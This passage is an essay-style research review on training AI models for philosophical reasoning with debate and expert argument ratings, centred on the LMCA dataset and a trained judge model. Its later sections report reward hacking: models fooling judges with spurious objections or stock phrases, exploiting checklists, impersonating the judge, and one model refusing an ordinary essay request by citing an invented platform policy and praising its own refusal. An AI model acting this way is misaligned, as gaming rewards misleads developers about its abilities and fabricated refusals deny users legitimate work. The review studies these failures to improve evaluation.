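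This result is encouraging because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and debate made the timing less important. But in early runs the critic's objections kept getting longer, and the judge, which was biased toward long answers, sided with the critic almost every time. The team had to penalise critiques over a set length, which was at most 150 words. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who trained on philosophical essays would notice if the critic always won, but would find it harder to tell whether it was fooling the judge, since most philosophical essays probably do deserve serious criticism.

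### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge philosophy debates will usually already have opinions on the question. Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19. People have strong and conflicting beliefs about COVID-19, but scientists have checked the facts. Debate helped people assess the claims.

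Carro and colleagues' experiments involved 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with no hidden evidence. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy on specific claims rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while the accuracy of a separate group who talked to a consultant fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent, and discussion among the judges added nothing.

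People can therefore change their minds for the better during a debate, even on a subject they don't know well. The gain was modest, though, because judges guessing between two claims would be right half the time. Some of the improvement from 41.3 percent may have come from judges who began to doubt a false belief and then guessed.

Models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each subject before the debate. With true beliefs, its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, and with false ones it fell from 13.1 to 8.1. Hearing two strong sets of arguments had apparently pushed it further toward what it already believed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it started with false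 beliefs. On a philosophical question, a developer would see only that the judge had become more consistent after the debate, and couldn't tell whether the debate had corrected a mistaken belief or reinforced what the judge already believed.

People care and disagree about controversial facts, as they do about philosophy, but Rahman's and Carro's teams could still look up who was right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) comes closer to philosophy by using subjective questions. The researchers recorded which position each model believed, described a judge with the opposite view, and let the model choose a side. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher ratings for quality. The second speaker also had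 a significant advantage. A verdict in such a debate can depend on the judge's known opinions, the speaking order and the debaters' beliefs, as well as on the arguments.

### What winning measures

The same is true of human debating competitions, where a good debater can win from either side of a motion. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered the model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Its opponents were 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2 percent of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

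The raters generally scored the model above the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for convincingness, evidence or originality. Much of the difference between them was therefore in presentation, and raters are easily swayed by style. The raters' opinions also tended to move toward whichever side they thought had won, whether a human or the model had argued for it.

These verdicts are a fair measure of debating skill, some of which is philosophical, such as anticipating objections and noticing when an opponent has changed the subject. They are little evidence of whether the motions are true. If a model wins a debate defending compatibilism and then wins another opposing it, its record shows that it argues well, but a judge who agreed with the winner each time would have reversed their view. In Irving and colleagues' game, the models choose their own answers, so they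 can learn which side is easier to defend. The experiments with known answers can't settle whether that side is also the true one in philosophy.

### Debate as a way of reflecting

A developer can set a less demanding goal for debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) consider defining the right answer as the one a person would give with their biases removed, all relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Debate would approximate this by showing the judge the best considerations on each side. On this view, the judge's intuition about the surgeon and the visitor is part of what the developer wants to learn, rather than a contamination, if it survives the strongest arguments against it.

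This is the best case for using debate in philosophy, and it is stronger for a developer who wants human-like philosophy than for one who wants correct answers. A debater rewarded for refuting the definition of knowledge as justified true belief might have found Gettier's counterexample before Gettier did, and most judges would then have rejected the definition for a good reason. But Irving and Askell also warn that debate may amplify the judge's existing inclinations. A judge willing to correct a bias will end up less biased, but one who enjoys hearing it confirmed may end up more biased.

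Researchers could find out which of these happens without knowing any philosophical answers. Irving and Askell suggest a test with job applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name sounds white or African American. Researchers can know that the name shouldn't matter without knowing whom the employer should hire. The disease programmes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment would provide a similar test in philosophy, since a debater would have a reason to point out that the wordings about deaths and survivors are equivalent. If debate improves reflection, it should shrink the 47-point gap between philosophers' choices under the two wordings.

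A second test would check whether verdicts last. Judges could give a probability for each of fifty conceptual questions before a debate, after eight statements and after sixteen, then hear a new pair of debaters argue the same question. Irving and colleagues propose a simple version of this, in which a debate has failed if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. A comparison group should spend the same amount of time thinking alone. If judges who heard the first debate change their minds less often than this group when they hear new arguments, the debate has probably brought them closer to a considered view. It would also help to recruit judges who start on opposite sides, to see whether debate brings their views together or drives them apart, as it did with some of the models.

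A third test would have the debaters swap sides. Suppose models X and Y debate compatibilism many times, with each speaking first equally often:

| What decides the debate | Compatibilism wins when X defends it | Compatibilism wins when Y defends it |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 70% | 70% |
| The debater | 70% | 30% |

In both rows, X wins 70 percent of its debates for compatibilism, so a developer who never swapped the sides couldn't tell the two cases apart. In the second row, the verdicts aren't evidence for or against compatibilism, and rewarding wins would train only debating skill.

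Verdicts that passed all these tests could still be wrong, because judges who share a mistaken intuition will give the same verdict no matter who argues or for how long. A verdict may also be stable only because the debaters missed the best objection, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as models improve. They should keep the test results out of the reward, because if both debaters were rewarded more when a verdict lasted, both would gain by withholding the strongest objection.

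## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A debate judge has to pick a side, so on a question such as free will, the judge's own opinion can easily decide the result. Cooper and colleagues instead collect argument ratings, in which raters score how good an argument is without having to say whether its conclusion is true.

The approach assumes that people disagree less about how good a philosophical argument is than about whether a philosophical conclusion is right, especially when they know what the argument is responding to. It also assumes that judging arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

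Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Bob has found a real gap if Alice hasn't mentioned infinity, but his objection is almost irrelevant if she said at the start that she was only discussing finite cases. Similarly, appealing to our intuitions about trolley problems would be sensible if Alice has ignored such intuitions, but weak if she has already explained why she distrusts them. A utilitarian and a Kantian could agree on how strong each objection is and still disagree about utilitarianism.

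Cooper and colleagues think such agreement is common. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet people on both sides often consider the same arguments important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is suggestive, but two people can both call an argument important when one thinks it is sound and the other thinks it is an instructive mistake. The dataset Cooper and colleagues built shows in more detail how much people agree.

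### What the raters score

The dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item pairs a position, which can be anything from a one-line claim to a long essay, with a critique of it. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. An expert scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
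|---|---|
| Centrality | How bad would it be for the position if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

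The centrality of an attack is roughly the proportion by which it would lower the probability of a position's conclusion if it succeeded. For example, a position might give X and Y each an independent 50 percent chance of being true and hold that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75 percent chance. Refuting X lowers this to 50 percent, a drop of one-third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one-third.

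Multiplying strength by centrality gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone who had found the position completely convincing should now be 75 percent confident in it. Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare raters, because raters often can't agree on how much to attribute to strength and how much to centrality. Suppose a critic says that a voting system is bad because it fails a certain criterion. The system does fail it, but the criterion doesn't matter. The product is low whichever claim a rater takes to be the critic's target. A rater who picks the claim that the system is good would give the critique high centrality and low strength, while one who picks the claim that the system meets the criterion would give it low centrality and high strength.

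The same thing happened with a real critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The critic argued that voters would still have to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave the argument a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Centrality multiplied by strength was 0.34 for Cooper and 0.32 for Finnveden, and both gave an overall score of 0.35.

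Several rules keep a view's popularity from affecting the scores. Pointing out that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, earns a strength of zero as an objection, and so does simply disagreeing. A critique also gets no credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it already, such as that a policy might have some downside. By contrast, all the signals based on votes, whether from raters or from a model's own samples, reward a view for being common.

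Raters' opinions can still affect the scores when a critic claims that something is intuitive. Raters score such a claim by combining their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive.

### A weak critique and a strong one

One position in LMCA attacks the is-ought gap, the doctrine that nobody can derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. It offers this derivation:

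1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and according to the position, both premises are factual. Two of the critiques look very similar. According to both, the argument is valid, but one of the premises already contains an "ought".

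The weak critique places the "ought" in premise 1, but that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The strong critique places the "ought" in premise 2. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three experts gave the weak critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the strong one 0.95, 1 and 1.

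Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9. Its reasoning included the point that defeats the critique, that premise 1 describes a belief, but still concluded that the content of the belief contained a hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models examples first made their reasoning more thorough and prevented some of these mistakes.

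The example is good evidence that argument ratings can measure something other than agreement. Both critiques defend the is-ought gap, so a reader who is sure the gap is real has the same reason to welcome both, yet the experts put them at opposite ends of the scale. The experts may have rated the strong critique a little too high. A defender of the derivation could reply that premise 2 doesn't mention obligations, and that it would be an ordinary factual claim if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs were about horses. Whether her moral beliefs turn it into a moral claim is a philosophical question, but the verdict on the weak critique doesn't depend on the answer.

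### Measuring a model's mistakes

Cooper and colleagues mainly score models by whether they put critiques of the same position in the right order. Suppose an expert gives two critiques the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $r_1$ higher, and a model gives them $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$. The model's loss on this pair is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_1 > \hat r_2 \\ (r_1 - r_2)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_1 = \hat r_2 \\ r_1 - r_2 & \text{if } \hat r_1 < \hat r_2 \end{cases}$$

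Emery Cooper gave the strong critique 1 and the weak one 0, so a model that reverses them loses a full point, and one that rates them equally loses half a point. If she had given them 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reversed them would lose only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. The weighted ranking error is the average of these losses over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

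In September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had a ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Claude Opus 4 had an error of 0.099, and the smallest version of GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally scored better than older and smaller ones, but letting a model reason at length first made little difference.

The ranking error ignores some serious mistakes. Opus 4's score of 0.9 for the weak critique would cost it nothing if it gave the strong one 0.95. So Cooper and colleagues also use a measure that compares the scores directly. Half of it is the error in the overall score, a fifth is the error in the product of strength and centrality, and the remaining dimensions share the rest. Call this the rating error. For Opus 4's response to the weak critique, compared with Emery Cooper's scores, it is

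$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.73$$

where the last term is for correctness, which the model scored at 1 and she scored at 0. Its average over the dataset was 0.242.

### How far the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated almost everything in the dataset, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same critiques. The table compares the colleagues' rating errors with GPT-5's on those critiques, with both measured against Cooper's first scores.

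| Second expert | Critiques in common | Expert's rating error | GPT-5's rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts were closer to her than the model was, by 22 to 33 percent. The way the team chose critiques may have widened this gap. They had models write many critiques and kept some because the best automated judges disagreed about them or wrongly rated them highly, so the dataset contains unusually many critiques that models are likely to misjudge. But most model-written critiques are weak, and the long ones that the team wrote are nearly always strong, so a model could score quite well by recognising who wrote a critique.

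To test agreement more closely, four experts rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Lukas Gloor also rated 43 of them and Lukas Finnveden 23, so each critique had between four and six raters. They first scored the critiques without seeing one another's scores, then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They had instructions to change a score only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed.

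| | Rating error against the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favors the experts somewhat, because the average includes their own scores but not GPT-5's. Excluding each rater's own scores would raise the experts' figures after discussion by roughly a fifth to a third, but they would still be well below GPT-5's. The experts' first scores also had a lower ranking error than GPT-5's, at 0.007 to 0.024 against 0.068, but the margin of error on GPT-5's figure was 0.07, so this result means little.

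Much of the early disagreement arose because raters read a position or critique differently, expected different amounts of detail, or misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true, not because their philosophical outlooks differed. Emery Cooper rechecked nearly all of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had automated judges' ratings to check against, but felt they added little beyond what she got from looking again.

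In one case, raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct and still agreed closely on its strength. This is exactly what the approach needs, though it is only one critique. On nearly all the large disagreements, the raters ended up within 0.3 of one another. Three exceptions remained:

- On one item, raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.
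- One position held that only interference by other people can limit someone's freedom, so a lack of money can't. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the first of them free to walk. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the example was.
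- Another position called for the state to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing forced relocation would already have taken this into account.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments makes judgments much less subjective, though not completely objective. Their raters agree well about arguments, but the paper has no comparable measurement of their disagreement about conclusions, so we can't tell whether they agree better about arguments. Asking each rater beforehand how likely they think each position is to be true would provide that measurement, and would also show whether people rate critiques of their own views more harshly.

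### The larger dataset and its ceiling

When the team first offered the data to other researchers, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, they described it as "half-baked". The version released in August 2026 is considerably larger:

| | Paper of September 2025 | Release of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

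The scoring has changed too, so new scores aren't comparable with those in the paper. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts', multiplied by 100. Random ratings would score about 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate, from how well the experts agree, that even ideal ratings would score only about 85. Ratings with that score would explain about 72 percent of the variation in the experts' scores, and Cooper and colleagues treat the rest as noise.

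In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 85 on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that they would start to approach it about a year later. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the wider Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA counts for 60 percent and tests of consistency and decision theory for 20 percent each. Even with perfect scores on the other two, it would need 56 on LMCA to reach that total. If it scored about 98 on decision theory, where the best models are near the maximum, and between 60 and 90 on consistency, its LMCA score would be between 60 and 70.

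Other tests suggest that models have improved but still fall short of humans. On the older ranking error, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.050 in a small evaluation reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. GPT-5 had scored 0.080 in 2025, though on a different selection of critiques. METR (2026) included LMCA among five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated capability measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in these tests scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

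A score of 85 would mean that a model judges arguments about as well as the experts' scores can measure. A higher score wouldn't necessarily be better, because a model could exceed 85 by copying Emery Cooper's quirks. A model would also lose points for noticing a flaw that all the experts had missed.

### What crowds think of arguments

Researchers collected ratings of arguments for years before LMCA, often from crowd workers paid for short online tasks. In the datasets IBM produced for Project Debater, its automated debating system, each argument is one or two sentences long and is rated on a single dimension. LMCA's raters typically spend five to fifteen minutes on even a short item.

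Webis-ArgQuality-20, another crowd-rated dataset, contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Workers made 13,952 comparisons, saying which of two arguments was better in its logic, its rhetoric or its contribution to settling the dispute. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested how well 12 openly available models could reproduce these choices. The best reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how often two workers would have agreed, and 0.49 might be mediocre or close to the best possible. LMCA has repeated ratings, which make it possible to estimate a ceiling for that dataset.

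When researchers collect several ratings per argument, agreement is usually only moderate. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg et al., 2025) reviews 103 datasets and argues that much of this disagreement is information rather than error. It holds that argument quality has no single correct answer, and that averaging the ratings erases minority judgments that the majority may come to share in a later generation. Few of the datasets can be used to study this, because only 24 preserve individual ratings, 45 have no information about who the raters were, and five record where the raters stood on the issue.

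LMCA's raters took nearly the opposite approach by talking until they mostly agreed. This seems right for their purpose, because many of their disagreements disappeared once somebody pointed out a misreading, and treating a misreading as a perspective would preserve the mistake. Romberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement isn't subjective. Their case is strongest for datasets that measure how persuasive an audience finds an argument, since people persuaded by different things aren't making a mistake. It also applies to the example about legs and freedom, where the raters still disagreed widely after hours of discussion. LMCA stores the scores from before and after discussion, so its users can separate these disagreements from mistakes.

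### Whose judgment the ratings record

The new release has only 679 more ratings than critiques, so for more than half of its 1,461 critiques, the expert "average" is a single score, nearly always Emery Cooper's. On the critique about legs and freedom, Cooper disagreed with the other three raters. In a similar disagreement where hers was the only score, a model that agreed with the other three would be marked down. Cooper and colleagues respond that in the cross-ratings, three other experts were closer to her scores than the best model was, which wouldn't have happened if her judgment were very idiosyncratic.

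This answer deals with one person's quirks but not with opinions that all the raters share. By August 2026 the four main raters worked together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Six people who read the same literature on decision theory and AI risk can agree on a mistake, just as philosophers who have learned from one another can. One of the positions being critiqued is a blog post by Oesterheld, and the team wrote some of the critiques it rated. The software hid the source of each critique, but raters could often tell when a model had written it.

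Raters' shared background could affect their scores. For example, one position holds that choosing an embryo that will grow into a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critic objects that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person, and the choice isn't worse for the deaf child, who would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this person-affecting view appealing at first, but it has some very counterintuitive consequences. When scoring the critique, the team tried to balance its initial appeal against how well it survives the known objections, but they didn't always agree on the right balance. Raters who had never met those objections would presumably score the critique higher.

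Cooper and colleagues concede that intuitions affected their ratings, and that the examples people find compelling tend to support conclusions they already hold. Some critiques can't be rated without relying on intuitions. If a position depends entirely on God's existence and the critic simply disputes it, scoring the critique means taking a view on whether God exists. They report, however, that conflicting intuitions caused much less disagreement than conflicting interpretations, and they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. I would expect a more varied group to disagree more about intuitions in particular, since people with similar backgrounds share more of them.

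A developer could test this cheaply by giving the 52 shared critiques to several other groups, such as Kantians, Catholic philosophers and specialists in Buddhist thought. If the approach is right, their scores should closely match the original scores on items like the Aunt Dahlia argument, and differ mainly where a critique relies on an intuition. The test should also vary the order of the critiques, because raters normally see critiques of the same position one after another, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases changes even experts' moral judgments.

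### From good arguments to a conclusion

If the ratings passed all these tests, a developer would know how good many arguments are, but not necessarily which conclusions to believe. For example, the strong critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument refutes it completely without showing that the is-ought gap is real. Someone who accepts the critique should return to what they believed about the gap before they heard the argument.

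A developer also cannot add up the scores for each side, because raters score every critique as if they had never heard any others. Two critiques that each refute half of a position leave a quarter of it standing if they are independent, but half if they make the same point in different words.

Even when critiques are independent, people who agree on every rating can still disagree about the conclusion. For example, one person might be 90 percent confident in utilitarianism and another only 20 percent, with both treating one rival theory as the only alternative. A simple rule would multiply a theory's probability by 0.75 when a critique refutes a quarter of it, then rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1.

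| Starting confidence in utilitarianism | After critiques that refute a quarter of each theory | After critiques that refute half of utilitarianism and a quarter of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 14% |

Two people who disagree don't change their views when the critiques on both sides are equally good. If one critique is better, both people shift in the same direction but remain almost as far apart.

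Cooper and colleagues claim only that evaluating arguments is useful for reaching conclusions, and they point out that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and considering arguments. But their evidence that people can agree about arguments counts partly against this claim. If both sides of a debate have long acknowledged the same arguments and still disagree, agreeing about the arguments was not enough to settle the debate. For example, the philosophers who divided 59 to 19 to 11 over free will in 2020 had presumably read many of the same papers.

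Argument ratings help most when nearly all the good critiques are on one side. Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would have scored close to 1, and the definition's defenders had no comparably good reply. A model that rated arguments well could recognise such a critique as soon as someone wrote it, and could tell people which of their beliefs depended on bad arguments. It would probably not change most people's views on free will, because every position there faces serious objections.

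## Using argument ratings as a training reward

The critiques in LMCA came from books, essays and models, and none of their writers had been trained to score well with the experts who rated them. To make a model argue better, a developer would have it write new critiques, score each one, and train it to write more like the ones that scored highest. Experts rate too slowly to supply the many thousands of scores that training needs, so the developer would need a judge model that rates as the experts do. The judge's ratings would have to stay accurate even as training rewarded the model for critiques the judge overrated.

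### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes such a judge, which researchers built in August 2026 from Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model. They showed it a position and a critique, asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability it gave to each digit. If it gives 60 percent to 7, 30 percent to 6 and 10 percent to 5, its average rating is 6.5, or 0.72 on LMCA's scale. This method takes one step of computation and gives the same result every time. The untrained model's ranking error was only slightly higher without written reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100).

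The researchers then trained the model on the experts' scores. The target for each critique was a bell curve over the digits 0 to 9, centred on the expert's score. If they had trained only the model's average score to match the expert's, the model could have rated a middling critique correctly by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9. The bell curve also kept the penalty for near misses small, which is sensible because the expert might have given a slightly different score on another day.

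Training used five different splits of the data into training and test sets, with three passes through each training set. The judge improved on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning at length, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average score of 0.72 and scored 29 percent of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none that high. For 42 equally bad critiques written by people, the share scored at 0.9 or higher fell from 10 percent to zero.

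The judge might simply have learned to distrust the way models write. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage. It could still be relying on something that survives rewording, such as a kind of objection that models overuse. Translation into Mandarin gave a less clear result, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. But three passes turned out to be too few. On one of the five divisions, the researchers trained for twelve passes, using only 262 critiques instead of 343:

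| Ranking error | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

So a few hundred expert ratings can halve a judge's error, at least on one split of the data. This is encouraging for philosophy, where expert ratings are slow to collect. A judge that rejects worthless critiques would also be useful early in training, when a model still writes many of them. Once the model stops writing them, the judge has to tell good critiques from excellent ones, and the experiment found much less improvement on that task.

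### When a model trains against the judge

The researchers say the natural next step is to train a model against their judge. They expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Nobody appears to have published this experiment yet. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA only to check whether training models to avoid risk had affected their conceptual reasoning, and found it largely unchanged.

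A clean result on 58 worthless critiques is weak evidence about what would happen if the ratings were used as a training reward. Imagine that a model's critiques normally score 0.9, but one in 10,000 is a worthless kind that happens to score 1. A test on 58 critiques would almost certainly miss it. The formula for RLHF multiplies the odds of that kind by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the worthless kind would remain very rare, but with a $\beta$ of 0.01, it would make up 69 percent of the model's output.

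The closest published test used ordinary requests instead of philosophy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the ratings of one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these ratings, then trained other models against those judges. As with the LMCA judge, the reward was an average over the digits 0 to 9. Every model trained against a judge that gave its rating without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking, though larger judges delayed this. Most of these models reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b kept falling.

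At least one model gamed its ratings even when the judge reasoned before rating. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models trained against them, but the researchers discovered the gaming when they read the outputs. Asked for an essay on habits, the model refused, cited a platform policy it had made up, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time.

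Agreement with the original ratings predicted these results poorly. The best judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the smaller reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but training with it led to very different behaviour. The LMCA judge also rates without reasoning, and it has been evaluated only by this kind of agreement.

The failures in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) are harder to spot than an invented policy and look more like bad philosophy. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a judge without the answer key accepted their answer as correct. In one of the 12 pairings of model and judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on average. In one accepted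 solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A philosophical essay can also go wrong through a single bad inference among many good ones, but a judge can't check that inference with arithmetic.

A developer could test the LMCA judge properly by having experts rate critiques from before and after training, without knowing which were which. At five to fifteen minutes each, 200 short critiques would take between 17 and 50 hours. Cooper and colleagues describe a check that takes less expert time, in which a second model is given the experts' ratings of existing critiques of a position and then rates a new one. They report that this is fairly accurate. Liu's results are still a reason to keep some human ratings, because outputs that fooled one judge also fooled another.

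### Scoring with a checklist

A judge may be harder to fool if it has to answer specific questions instead of giving an overall impression. Rubric-based rewards, which became popular in 2025, work this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each question in medicine and science, usually with a good reference answer to work from. Each item has a weight $w_j$, and a judge model decides whether the answer satisfies it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is

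$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here is how a checklist might look for an essay on whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, using their weights:

| Item | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an argument for its conclusion | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the patient's right to decide | Essential | 1.0 |
| States and answers the strongest objection | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses a concrete case | Optional | 0.3 |
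| Avoids misreporting the opposing view | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An essay that does everything on the checklist except answer the objection scores 3.2 out of 3.9, or 0.82. In another version, which worked better overall, the judge reads the checklist and gives a single rating.

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training the same small model with each and scoring its answers to 1,000 medical questions:

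| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

These gains are large, but GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the test, so some of them may reflect its particular weaknesses. The improvement over direct ratings was smaller, at up to 7 percent, on a science test with an answer key, where a model can't gain points by swaying a judge. The third row is the most relevant to philosophy because questions such as free will have no reference answer. Even without one, a checklist did much better than a plain rating.

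### How models exploit checklists

Less than a year later, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined what such training rewards by comparing the training judge's decisions with those of a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the items that the model being trained had newly gained credit for near the start of training. By the end, that share had risen to 65 percent. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

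Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, left the required point unsaid, or made a related but different point. All three mistakes would be easy to exploit in the essay about the doctor. For example, the sentence "Some will object that lying destroys trust, but this objection fails" states an objection without answering it, but a lenient judge would still tick the item and raise the essay's score from 0.82 to 1.

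Even a perfect judge wouldn't fix this, because the checklist itself may be incomplete. When the panel of three models used the checklists, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of medical prompts. Without the checklists, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90 percent of the checklists' weight rewarded including something and under 9 percent rewarded avoiding a fault, though they present only correlations.

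This is a serious problem for philosophy, where one equivocation can ruin an essay that mentions every relevant consideration. LMCA's ratings are better designed in this respect because its experts mark a critique down for false claims and for material that adds nothing, but a model judge has to notice those faults to do the same.

Other exploits do not depend on a particular checklist. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automated optimiser raised its pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by wrapping every explanation in stock phrases full of terms the judge rewarded. A critic of philosophical arguments could do the same with "equivocates" and "begs the question". When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without an opposing critic, it learned to impersonate the judge and to declare problems flawed. Declaring a problem flawed would be harder to catch as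 a trick in philosophy, because rejecting a question as confused is sometimes the right answer.

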